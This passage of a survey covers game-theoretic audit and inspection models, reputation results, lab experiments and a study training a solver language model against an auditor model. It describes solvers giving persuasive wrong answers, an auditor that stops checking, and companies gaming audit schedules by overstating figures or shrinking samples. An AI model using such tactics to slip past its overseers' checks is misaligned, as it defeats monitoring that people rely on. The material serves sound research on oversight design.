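A record of kept promises can help with this problem. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) studies a patient player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once. The patient player tells each opponent what it will do, and the opponents learn something about whether it kept its word in the past. If they have slight doubts about which actions are feasible for the patient player, then in every equilibrium that player can secure the payoff from its best pure commitment. If all of its actions are always feasible, some equilibria give it a low payoff. For the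 auditor in the running example, the best pure commitment is to audit every time, which is worth −1, so even where such a guarantee applies, it falls well short of −0.4.

### When only the audits are visible

Most auditors don't use a published lottery to decide when to audit, so developers see which audits took place but not how likely each one was. They also can't tell whether the auditor skipped an audit or none was due.

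Suppose the auditor has promised a rate of 0.4 but audits with probability 0.3. At this lower rate, a violation gives the developer 0.5 on average. To detect the difference, the developer could count audits and test whether the count is consistent with 0.4. With a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the lower rate, the number of rounds it needs is

(1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7))² / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 181.

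That is 15 years of monthly rounds. An auditor with a discount factor of 0.9 gives almost no weight to anything that far ahead.

| True audit rate | Rounds needed to tell it from 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 181 |
| 0.39 | about 18,800 |

Large lapses in auditing show up quickly, but small ones are almost impossible to detect. If the auditor stops altogether, six rounds without an audit are already suspicious, because they would occur less than 5 percent of the time at an audit rate of 0.4.

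A developer wouldn't wait for statistical significance, though. If it started out thinking that rates of 0.3 and 0.4 were equally likely, it would violate from the first round, since their average, 0.35, is below the deterrence threshold. An auditor that relies on its record must therefore aim for a rate somewhat above the threshold. Evidence also accumulates slowly for a developer that updates its beliefs every round. If the true rate is 0.3, the odds in favour of 0.3 over 0.4 double about every 32 rounds on average.

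The missing lottery also lowers the best payoff the auditor can achieve. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) reports a version of the folk theorem that Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and Eric Maskin proved in 1990, for a patient player whose opponents each care only about the current round. Each pair of a mixed strategy for the patient player and a best response to it has a lowest payoff among the actions the patient player mixes between. The theorem shows that the patient player's payoff cannot exceed the highest of these lowest payoffs.

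In the running example the limit is −1, which is the auditor's payoff from auditing a compliant developer. Any strategy that deters the developer involves some auditing, and an unbound auditor will randomise only if skipping an audit is no better for it than carrying one out. Skipping an audit gives the auditor 1 more now, so it must lead to enough extra violations later to cancel that gain. On average, the auditor therefore does no better than if it audited every time.

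The auditor can reach this limit while auditing with probability 0.4 in every round, if its discount factor is at least 0.7. Developers are indifferent between complying and violating at that rate, and they violate a little more often after rounds without an audit. The next table compares this equilibrium with the others that have the same audit rate.

| What later developers can see | Audit probability | Average violation probability | Auditor's payoff |
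|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one-round Nash) | 0.4 | 1/7 | −1.43 |
| Which audits took place | 0.4 | 1/12 | −1 |
| The lottery and the audits | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The limit of −1 may not apply if the same developer plays throughout, because its behavior today can then depend on what it expects to gain or lose later.

### A reputation for auditing

The developer's doubt about what kind of auditor it faces can also replace commitment. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) studies one long-lived player facing a sequence of opponents who each play once and have seen all previous play. The opponents assign some positive probability, however small, to the long-lived player always playing the pure strategy it would most like to commit to. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, in every Nash equilibrium, an extremely patient player gets at least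 about as much as it would from that commitment.

The running example shows why. Suppose each developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the auditor is a zealot who always audits, and an ordinary auditor imitates the zealot. A developer violates only if it expects an audit with probability 0.4 or less. If the auditor audits anyway, the probability that it is a zealot rises by a factor of at least 1/0.4 = 2.5. Five such audits raise it from 1 percent to at least about 98 percent, and anything above 40 percent deters the next developer. So at most five developers violate, however unlikely they initially thought an ordinary auditor was to audit.

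Each of these violations leaves the auditor with a payoff 3 lower than it gets from auditing a compliant developer. If they all happen in the first five rounds and the discount factor is 0.99, the auditor's average payoff is −1.15, which is better than the Nash payoff of −1.43. At a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee is only −2.23, which is useless because an ordinary auditor can get more in the one-round equilibrium. Patience matters because the auditor takes early losses to build a reputation that benefits it later.

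Reputation thus selects among the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* explains that adding a committed type rules out equilibria in which the patient player gets less than its commitment payoff. In the running example, the auditor's commitment payoff is −1, which is also the upper limit on its equilibrium payoff without a lottery, so only that payoff survives.

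A reputation for random auditing is worth more. In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), Fudenberg and Levine let opponents see only outcomes that depend partly on chance. If these outcomes reveal the long-lived player's strategy over time, the payoff of a very patient player approaches the most it could get by publicly committing to any strategy, including a mixed one. Developers can learn the audit rate from how often audits occur. If they suspect that the auditor always audits at a rate just above 0.4, a sufficiently patient auditor can therefore get close to −0.4 without a lottery. But developers learn about rates so slowly that the auditor's discount factor may have to be extremely close to one.

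These results assume that each opponent plays only once and knows the whole history of play, which doesn't suit every auditor. An AI company may expect to deal with the same auditor for years, so unlike an opponent who plays once, it may accept a loss now to influence the auditor later. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) relaxes the assumption about history for a particular class of games, in which a patient player can secure its commitment payoff even if its opponents remember only the last few rounds.

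A deeper objection is that the theory doesn't explain why an auditor would be a committed type. As *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) points out, such a type keeps to the same strategy even if its payoffs or patience change. A statute or an ingrained professional habit could make an auditor behave this way, but an auditor bound by statute has already solved its commitment problem. *Trust and Betrayals* therefore develops a model in which every type is free to break its word and the types differ only in their payoffs. The most trustworthy type in that model doesn't behave like the committed type.

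### Why such reputations fade

A reputation for random auditing may also be temporary. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that a player can't forever keep a false reputation for conduct that wouldn't be an equilibrium if opponents knew the player's type, because they eventually learn it.

Suppose developers are 99 percent sure that the auditor is bound to a rate of 0.45, and they think an unbound auditor would audit with probability 0.2. One round without an audit lowers their confidence only to 98.6 percent, and they keep complying. An unbound auditor can therefore skip an audit with almost no damage to its reputation. The same is true in the next round, so the auditor keeps skipping, and over time developers can tell from the low frequency of audits that it is not bound.

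The auditor can't avoid exposure by imitating the bound type perfectly. If developers expected both types to audit at a rate of exactly 0.45, they would learn nothing about the auditor's type from whether an audit took place. Auditing would then not improve the auditor's reputation, so an unbound auditor would have no reason to do it. Cripps and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why the player must keep risking its reputation, although their proof also covers more complicated equilibria.

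Their theorem mainly concerns games in which opponents see only noisy signals of what the player did. If everyone sees the player's actions clearly and its reputation is for a pure strategy, such as auditing every time, one departure exposes the player, and the fear of exposure can sustain the reputation forever. The theorem does apply to clearly visible actions when the reputation is for a mixed strategy, because missing one audit doesn't expose an auditor that is supposed to miss some. It also requires the opponent to have only one best response to the promised strategy. An audit rate of 0.45 meets this condition, but at exactly 0.4 the developer is indifferent between complying and not complying. A reputation for exactly 0.4 could therefore last, but the developer might not comply.

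This result is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's because they concern different periods. Fudenberg and Levine calculate a patient player's average payoff from the start of the relationship, and the profitable years of a good reputation can account for most of that average even if the reputation later collapses. Cripps and colleagues hold patience fixed and study what happens eventually. Their result may be more relevant to an outsider who wants to know whether developers comply with an agency that has existed for decades.

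An auditor's reputation seems to last only if something keeps renewing developers' doubt about whether the auditor is bound. For example, if an agency sometimes replaces its head, developers can never be sure that the current one is unbound, and each new head has a reputation to build.

### Developers that test the auditor

Whether a reputation lasts also depends on whether agents misbehave. *Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation* (Özdoğan and Barlo, 2020) studies a regulator that may be a type that always audits diligently. When agents behave well, the public signal is the same whether or not the regulator was diligent. Only misconduct can reveal anything about the regulator, because a diligent one sometimes catches it and a lazy one never does.

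If each agent acts once and cares only about its own payoff, a patient regulator can build a reputation that never fades. Once agents are confident enough that the regulator is tough, they all behave well, so no evidence ever appears that it isn't. The regulator then stops auditing and gets more than its commitment payoff, which in the running example would mean 0 instead of −0.4. This differs from what Cripps and colleagues found because here the public record shows only the results of audits, so agents don't notice when the regulator stops.

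A single long-lived agent has a reason to experiment, since it can profit for years from learning that the regulator is lazy. Özdoğan and Barlo show that if both sides are patient and the agent occasionally misbehaves, no Nash equilibrium has permanent good behaviour on average. Each unpunished offence makes the agent more confident that nobody is checking, and the regulator can't observe this change. They mention Bernard Madoff, who ran a fraudulent investment scheme from the early 1990s until his arrest in 2008, although the US Securities and Exchange Commission had investigated him several times since 1992.

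When there are several firms, each can learn from what happens to the others. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Learning, Enforcement, and Reputation*, study a two-period model in which firms test a regulator through their own misconduct. A strong reputation always benefits the regulator if the firms can't observe each other's cases, but often backfires if they can. When the regulator cares a lot about its reputation, enforcement against one firm encourages misconduct by the others, and this effect outweighs the effect of firms learning from one another. When it cares less, both effects deter misconduct.

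The lottery works because everyone can see whether the auditor kept its word, which is a reason to publish audit results. But transparency can also do harm in *Peer Learning, Enforcement, and Reputation*, where firms see each other's misconduct and how the regulator responds.

### An auditor that may be unable to audit

The models so far assume that an auditor can always audit if it wants to. In practice it may lack staff or access, and a developer that sees no audits may suspect that the auditor is unable to audit, or that it is lazy. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models this suspicion. A constrained auditor audits at a low fixed rate. A functioning auditor chooses between low and high effort, and high effort makes an audit more likely but not certain. The developer is also one of two types, either committed to compliance or willing to violate if it benefits from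 doing so.

After each round, both sides see one of three outcomes: no audit, a clean audit, or a finding of a violation. A finding ends the relationship. A clean audit doesn't prove compliance, because audits sometimes miss violations.

In Lukyanov's main numerical example, a constrained auditor audits with probability 0.02, and a functioning one with probability 0.2 at low effort and 0.8 at high effort. An audit catches a violation 90 percent of the time. The developer gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one, so deterring a violation in a single round requires an expected audit rate of about 0.22. At the start, the developer thinks the auditor is equally likely to be constrained or functioning.

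If a functioning auditor always exerts high effort, the developer updates its estimate of the audit rate as follows when no audit takes place.

| Rounds without an audit | Probability that the auditor is constrained | Expected audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

The expected rate falls because a missed audit is much more likely to come from a constrained auditor, even though neither type of auditor has changed its behaviour. If the developer cares only about the current round, it starts to violate after one missed audit. This gives a functioning auditor even more reason to try hard, but its effort can't restore deterrence while the developer doubts that the auditor can audit. Lukyanov calls this combination of maximum effort and low expected enforcement a capacity trap.

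In this situation a promise to try hard has no value, since a functioning auditor is already doing all it can. Proof that it has the necessary staff and access would help, because the developer's doubts are about the auditor's capacity.

A developer that looks ahead may keep complying at a lower audit rate, because a finding would end a relationship it hopes to profit from. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits still leads to the trap in every sequential equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, both sides act optimally at each point, given reasonable beliefs about the past. The proof assumes that the developer does not seem too likely to be committed to compliance, since the auditor might otherwise not think high effort worthwhile. With a 5 percent chance that the developer is committed, the proof requires the following numbers of consecutive missed audits.

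| Discount factor | Missed audits that guarantee the trap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 |
| 0.9 | 575 |
| 0.95 | 1,396 |
| 0.99 | 9,892 |

These numbers are far larger than the one or two in the previous table, partly because the proof allows for a functioning auditor that made only a low effort before the trap. A missed audit is then much weaker evidence of the auditor's type. For impatient players, a simpler argument gives much shorter runs. At a discount factor of 0.5, seven missed audits are enough, even with a 10 percent chance that the developer is committed.

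Lukyanov warns that the trap could begin much earlier than these numbers, which are not predictions of when it starts. He also does not show that the trap is likely. At a discount factor of 0.9, the proof guarantees only about a 5-in-a-million chance of a long enough run.

He solves a two-round example completely, and it gives a better sense of how behaviour might change. The example uses somewhat different audit rates and starts with a 72 percent chance that the auditor is constrained.

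| | Expected audit rate | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Second round, after a clean audit | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Second round, after no audit | 0.13 | 0.95 |

After a missed audit, every developer that isn't committed to compliance violates. The chance of an undetected violation in the second round is then 83 percent, compared with 12 percent after a clean audit.

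A clean audit shows that the auditor was able to act, and it also makes the developer look more trustworthy. If the players in the main example are in the trap, one clean audit makes the odds that the auditor is constrained 40 times lower and raises the probability that the developer is committed to compliance from 5 to 34 percent. Further missed audits can revive doubts about the auditor, but confidence in the developer never falls as long as the relationship lasts. After enough clean audits, Lukyanov's theorem no longer determines what either side does.

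The theorem also assumes that a functioning auditor, even at low effort, audits more often than a constrained one. Otherwise a missed audit might not indicate a lack of capacity. Both sides need a record of every audit, including those that found nothing. Because a finding ends the relationship, the model fits a developer that loses its licence better than one that pays a fine and continues operating.

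Lukyanov also compares two auditing systems with the same average capacity. In the first, a constrained auditor audits with probability 0.1 and a functioning auditor at high effort with probability 0.7. In the second, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. If there is a 75 percent chance that the auditor is constrained, and a functioning auditor would make a high effort, the expected audit rate is 0.25 in both systems. One missed audit lowers it to 0.16 in the first system but only to 0.24 in the second, which is still enough to deter a violation in a single round. An agency worried about losing credibility during quiet periods may therefore do better to raise its minimum capacity than its maximum.

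## Experiments with people and with trained models

In one laboratory experiment, people in the auditor's role audited almost as often as the Nash equilibrium predicts, but people in the developer's role violated much less often than it predicts. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016), participants played an audit game over many rounds, with employers in the auditor's role and employees in the developer's. In each round, the employee chose whether to work or shirk while the employer chose whether to inspect. The payoffs were as follows, with the employer's first.

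| | Employee works | Employee shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | 30, 20 | 10, 15 |
| **No inspection** | 45, 20 | 5, 35 |

An employee is indifferent between working and shirking at an inspection rate of 75 percent, so this is the rate in both the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria. The next table adds the commitment solution and an estimate of the employer's observed payoff, which assumes that the two sides' choices are independent.

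| | Inspection | Shirking | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash (one round) | 75% | 75% | 15 |
| Commitment | 75% | 0% | 33.75 |
| Observed | 70% | 46% | about 22.5 |

Neither side gave its best response to the other's average behaviour. When employers inspect 70 percent of the time, an employee gets 21 from shirking and 20 from working, yet employees worked more than half the time. When employees shirk 46 percent of the time, an employer gets about 21 from inspecting and 27 from not inspecting, yet employers mostly inspected. As a result, employers who weren't bound to an inspection rate still got around 40 percent of the commitment gain.

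In a repeated game, this behaviour need not be a mistake, because an inspection may discourage shirking in later rounds. Nosenzo and colleagues show that repetition also allows the arrangement described earlier, with no audits and an occasional violation. The players were far from that arrangement, with an inspection rate of 70 percent.

### Fines, bonuses and the penalty paradox

In other versions of the experiment, employers could also punish or reward employees after seeing what they had done. An employer could spend up to 5 points, and the employee lost or gained three times as much. A selfish employer in a single round would never spend any points, so the one-round prediction stays the same. But shirking fell to 29 percent both when employers could punish after an inspection and when they could reward after one. When employers could give rewards without inspecting first, shirking fell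 to 15 percent. Letting them punish without inspecting brought no further improvement.

In the hospital model of Blocki and colleagues, imposing a penalty also harms the auditor, so an auditor that hasn't committed to a penalty never imposes one. The laboratory results suggest that an auditor's freedom to punish or reward can deter violations even without such a commitment, at least in a repeated relationship.

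*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for violations with bonuses for compliance. Standard theory predicted that fines would reduce violations and bonuses would increase them. In Tsebelis's penalty paradox, neither has any effect. The standard predictions can differ from Tsebelis's if the employer keeps the fines and pays the bonuses. In the game above, a fine of 10 for each employee caught shirking would then lower the Nash shirking rate from 75 to 50 percent. A bonus of 10 for each employee found working would make inspections more expensive and raise the rate to 83 percent.

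Fines deterred violations in the experiment. *Bankers, beware*, a research briefing by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, reports that bonuses did not make employees work harder, and that employers and employees together earned 19 percent more with fines than with bonuses. Employers received the benefit, while employees earned less than they did without fines.

Heiko Rauhut's experiments of 2009 and 2015 also studied punishment and incentives in inspection games. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, summarise the laboratory evidence from Rauhut and from Nosenzo and colleagues: higher punishment reduces inspection, as Tsebelis predicted, but offenders respond to penalties more than his mixed equilibrium predicts.

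Employers in the 2016 experiment could choose again in every round, so the results don't show how employees would respond to an employer committed to a published inspection rate. Huck and Müller did test commitment, but their leaders committed to a single action, not to probabilities over actions. To test a Stackelberg audit policy, an experimenter could let the employer choose and announce an inspection rate, then have a computer decide at random, at that rate, when to inspect. Deterrence might be weaker than the theory predicts. With the payoffs above and an inspection rate of 80 percent, an employee gets 20 on average from working and 19 from shirking, and people may not respond reliably to a difference of one point. The employer's average payoff is 33 if the employee works but only 9 if the employee shirks.

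### Two models trained against each other

Agarwal and colleagues apply the audit game to language models. A solver takes the developer's role and answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to check the answers. Both are models trained to earn more reward.

The solver gets a reward r_A if an audit finds its answer good or if there is no audit, and a lower reward r_M if an audit finds its answer bad. It also gets Ω for any bad answer, which represents a tendency from earlier training to give persuasive but wrong answers. The auditor gets r_catch for catching a bad answer, loses r_fp if it audits a good one, and pays r_audit for each audit. If Ω is positive but smaller than r_A − r_M, and catching a bad answer is worth more than an audit costs, the only equilibrium is mixed:

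probability of a good answer = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

probability of an audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

For example, let r_A = 1, r_M = −1, Ω = 0.5, r_catch = 1, r_fp = 1 and r_audit = 0.2. The auditor then audits 25 percent of the time, and 40 percent of answers are good. If r_M falls to −3, the audit rate halves and the share of good answers stays the same, as in the penalty paradox.

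In this model the auditor loses nothing when it misses a bad answer, so it resembles the auditor paid by findings. With the numbers above, its Nash payoff is 0. If it committed to auditing 25 percent of the time, its payoff would be −0.3 against a solver that always gave good answers and 0.2 against one that always gave bad answers. Its best commitment would therefore encourage bad answers. Any useful commitment would have to come from the principal (the person or organisation overseeing the training), whose goals differ from what the auditor is rewarded for.

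Training may also fail to reach the mixed equilibrium. Suppose each model adjusts its behaviour in small steps towards whatever currently gives it a higher payoff. When audits are frequent, the solver's answers improve. The auditor then audits less, the answers get worse, and the auditor audits more again. In the simplest version of this process, the two probabilities circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is not in general a stable attractor, a point that training moves towards and stays near. They add that there may be no setting of the models' weights that produces the required probabilities.

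They therefore change the rewards during training. The aim is to keep the models near a state in which the solver gives good answers and the auditor rarely audits, although this is not an equilibrium. After each stage of training, a controller program tests both models and scores the results by the principal's values:

| Outcome | Value to the principal |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, no false alarm | 1 |
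| Wrong answer, caught | 0.5 |
| Solver declines to answer | 0.1 |
| Correct answer, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong answer, missed | −1 |

The controller then chooses one of eight sets of rewards for the next stage. It favours sets that have recently scored well but keeps trying the others.

### Results on coding tasks

In the main experiment, the solver and the auditor both started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small language model for programming. The solver either wrote a program or declined the task. The auditor either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or declined to flag anything. Agarwal and colleagues used 200 tasks held out of training to measure the hallucination rate, the share of all samples in which the solver submitted an incorrect program.

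| Training method | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The rate with changing rewards is 52 percent lower than with the best of the three baselines. However, each method had only one training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

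A solver can also lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer. When the researchers trained a solver alone and gave it a small reward for declining, it declined 97.5 percent of tasks and hallucinated on 1 percent. The solver trained with changing rewards was more selective. When the researchers made it answer every task, it failed 86 percent of the tasks it would have declined, compared with 58 percent of all tasks.

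This solver seems to have learned mainly which tasks to decline. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, its hallucination rate was 57 percent, compared with 84 percent for the solver trained on fixed rewards of 0 or 1, but it also solved fewer tasks. When forced to answer, it failed 85 percent of the tasks, about the same as the original model's hallucination rate.

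It is also unclear how much the controller's choices helped. Over 80 stages, it used each set of rewards between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.26 to 0.28. The default set ranked third, although it did badly when the researchers kept it fixed. Changing the rewards may therefore have mattered more than which set the controller chose. A baseline that switched between the sets at random could test this, but none of the three baselines did.

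The run with fixed default rewards gives the most direct evidence on the auditor's incentives. Partway through training, the auditor declined to flag anything 99.7 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver improving until the auditor had too little reason to inspect. That matches the theory's account of an auditor that hasn't committed to an inspection rate. But about 60 percent of answers to the held-out tasks were still wrong at the end, so many bugs remained. The default rewards also penalised invalid tests heavily, so the auditor may have stopped partly because it wrote poor tests.

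### Changing rewards is not commitment

An auditor that has committed to a rate keeps auditing after the developer becomes reliable. With changing rewards, the audit rate isn't fixed, because the auditor does whatever its current rewards encourage. The principal moves first, since it sets the rewards before the models adapt to them, but it can change them once it sees the results.

The models also need time to adapt. With about the same total training, 40 long stages produced better results than 80 shorter ones, and 160 very short stages produced worse results.

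Agarwal and colleagues also propose a scheme closer to commitment, though their main experiments don't use it. A judge, such as a human reviewer, checks every answer the auditor flags and a fixed share of the others, chosen at random. That share stays the same however good the solver seems to be, and neither model learns in advance which answers the judge will check. If the auditor flags nothing and the judge is always right, the share must exceed Ω/(r_A − r_M) to deter bad answers. This is the same deterrence threshold as before, 25 percent in the example above.

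### Keeping a fixed audit rate against a learner

A developer that learns from experience can respond to an audit rate without knowing it in advance. Over enough rounds, a no-regret learner's average payoff is at least about as high as if it had played its best single action throughout. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a player facing such a learner can get an average payoff as close as it likes to its Stackelberg payoff. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

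The player repeats a mixed strategy close to its best commitment, adjusted slightly so that the learner has a single best response. In the running example of the single costly audit, if the auditor audits with probability 0.45 in every round, a violation gives the developer −0.25 on average, compared with 0 from complying. A developer with total regret R can therefore have violated at most 4R times on average. If R is twice the square root of the number of rounds, that limit is eight times the square root.

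| Rounds | Maximum regret | Maximum violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.8% |

The guarantee is therefore useful for automated checks on millions of model outputs, but it says almost nothing about annual audits of a company.

Deng and colleagues also show that if the learner has only two actions, such as complying and violating, the other player can't get more than the Stackelberg payoff in the long run, even by changing its strategy over time. Suppose the auditor in the running example audits every round for the first 40 percent of rounds, then stops. A developer that chooses whichever action has the higher total payoff so far would comply throughout, because violating would have lost it 3 per round during the audits, and the later gains of 2 per round cancel that loss only at the end. The auditor still audits in 40 percent of rounds,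 so its average payoff is −0.4, the same as under commitment.

Against such a developer, the auditor gains nothing in the long run by abandoning a steady audit rate near the threshold, so it may not need a binding commitment to that rate. But a developer that noticed the audits had stopped would violate the rules at once, so the steady rate is safer than the front-loaded schedule.

With three or more actions, a learner can be easier to exploit. Deng and colleagues give this example, in which the payoff of the learner's opponent comes first and ε is a very small positive number.

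| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The first player's Stackelberg payoff is 0. Suppose it plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second half, against a learner that plays whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. In the first half, the learner plays Left and the first player gets 0. Soon after the switch, Left's total falls below zero. Middle's total is still negative from the first half and recovers only at the end, so the learner plays Right, whose total is zero. The first player gets 2 in almost every round of the second half, or about 1 per round over the whole game.

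An auditor might exploit a developer in a similar way if the developer can choose between several violations. The learner can prevent this by meeting a stricter standard, called no swap regret. It must do about as well as it would have done by replacing any one action with another in every round where it played the first. The other player then can't get more than its Stackelberg payoff in the long run.

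The guarantee also weakens when several developers learn at once. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the player facing them gets less than its Stackelberg payoff.

An auditor that doesn't know the developer's payoffs must also find the right audit rate by trial and error. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), the number of rounds this takes can grow exponentially with the number of actions. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) notes that the leader's problem is also discontinuous. In the running example, the auditor's payoff jumps at the deterrence threshold, but trials well below the threshold give little sign of this.

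The Stackelberg guarantee requires one side to hold its strategy steady while the other learns, but in the coding experiment both models learned. Deng and colleagues explain that if both sides are no-regret learners, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by switching to one fixed action for the whole game. This condition is weaker than Nash equilibrium and can allow many patterns of auditing and violation.

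### Firms that learn where the limit is

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error and imitate profitable competitors. Each firm chooses among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. The paper compares vague rules with machine-readable ones that firms can interpret more precisely, and tries several kinds of regulator. The table gives averages from the last 30 percent of each run, over 30 runs per regime.

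| Rule and regulator | Firms just inside the limit | Firms over the limit | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed | 36.7% | 22.3% | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable, fixed | 41.1% | 27.1% | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable, updated | 40.9% | 22.4% | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable, learning regulator | 38.2% | 18.5% | 0.183 |
| Machine-readable, anti-gaming | 38.0% | 21.1% | 0.177 |

Machine-readable rules led more firms to operate just inside the legal limit and more to exceed it. Most of the first effect came from other changes that He assumed would accompany such rules, including faster adjustment and easier imitation. When He made only the enforcement signal more precise, 37.6 percent of firms were just inside the limit, compared with 41.3 percent when He made all the changes.

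The anti-gaming regulator randomised part of its auditing and also reviewed firms when a noisy measure of harm rose. The reviews reduced harm much more than the randomisation did. Harm was 0.177 with both, 0.179 without the randomisation and 0.197 without the reviews. Raising the audit rate from 12 to 16 percent, with neither randomisation nor reviews, left harm at 0.196. An auditor of AI developers might also gain more by checking for harm directly than by making its visits less predictable.

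The learning regulator had the lowest violation rate, but it changed its rules far more often than the other regulators. The simulation uses invented payoffs and doesn't solve for an equilibrium, so it can't show whether firms would behave as the Nash or Stackelberg equilibrium predicts. It does show a drawback of clear rules that the earlier games leave out. Publishing the audit odds helps the auditor in those games, but publishing exactly what counts as a violation may help firms stay just short of one.

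### Gaming a published schedule

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure about its system in each of 12 rounds. The auditor commits to an audit policy, and then the company commits to a reporting strategy. This is the order of moves in a Stackelberg game, but the benchmark has no payoffs and computes no best responses. It tests five reporting strategies, such as delaying bad news, against five audit policies.

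In one strategy, the company overstates the figure by 0.05 in every round without an audit. If the auditor publishes the dates of its audits, no policy in the benchmark catches this company. If the auditor draws four dates at random and keeps them secret, the company has to guess them. Burnat and Davidson tested a company that overstated the figure in every round and one that reported honestly only on four dates it had guessed. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs, usually within the first few rounds. These results support publishing the probability of an audit but keeping the chosen dates secret.

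A company can also weaken the evidence by reporting on fewer cases. The auditor allows for statistical error, so it accepts larger discrepancies when a report covers fewer cases. It flags a discrepancy above about 0.031 with 1,000 cases, but only above about 0.098 with 100. A company that cuts its sample to 100 can overstate the figure by 0.05 in every round without being flagged, even if the auditor checks every report. If the auditor requires at least 500 cases, it catches this company at the first audit, but it would also flag a company that simply has few cases.

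The secret schedule did well partly because both companies misreported often. A company that overstated its figure in only one of the 12 rounds would have a one-in-three chance of being audited in that round. Whether that would deter it depends on the gain from overstating and the penalty for being caught, which the benchmark leaves out.
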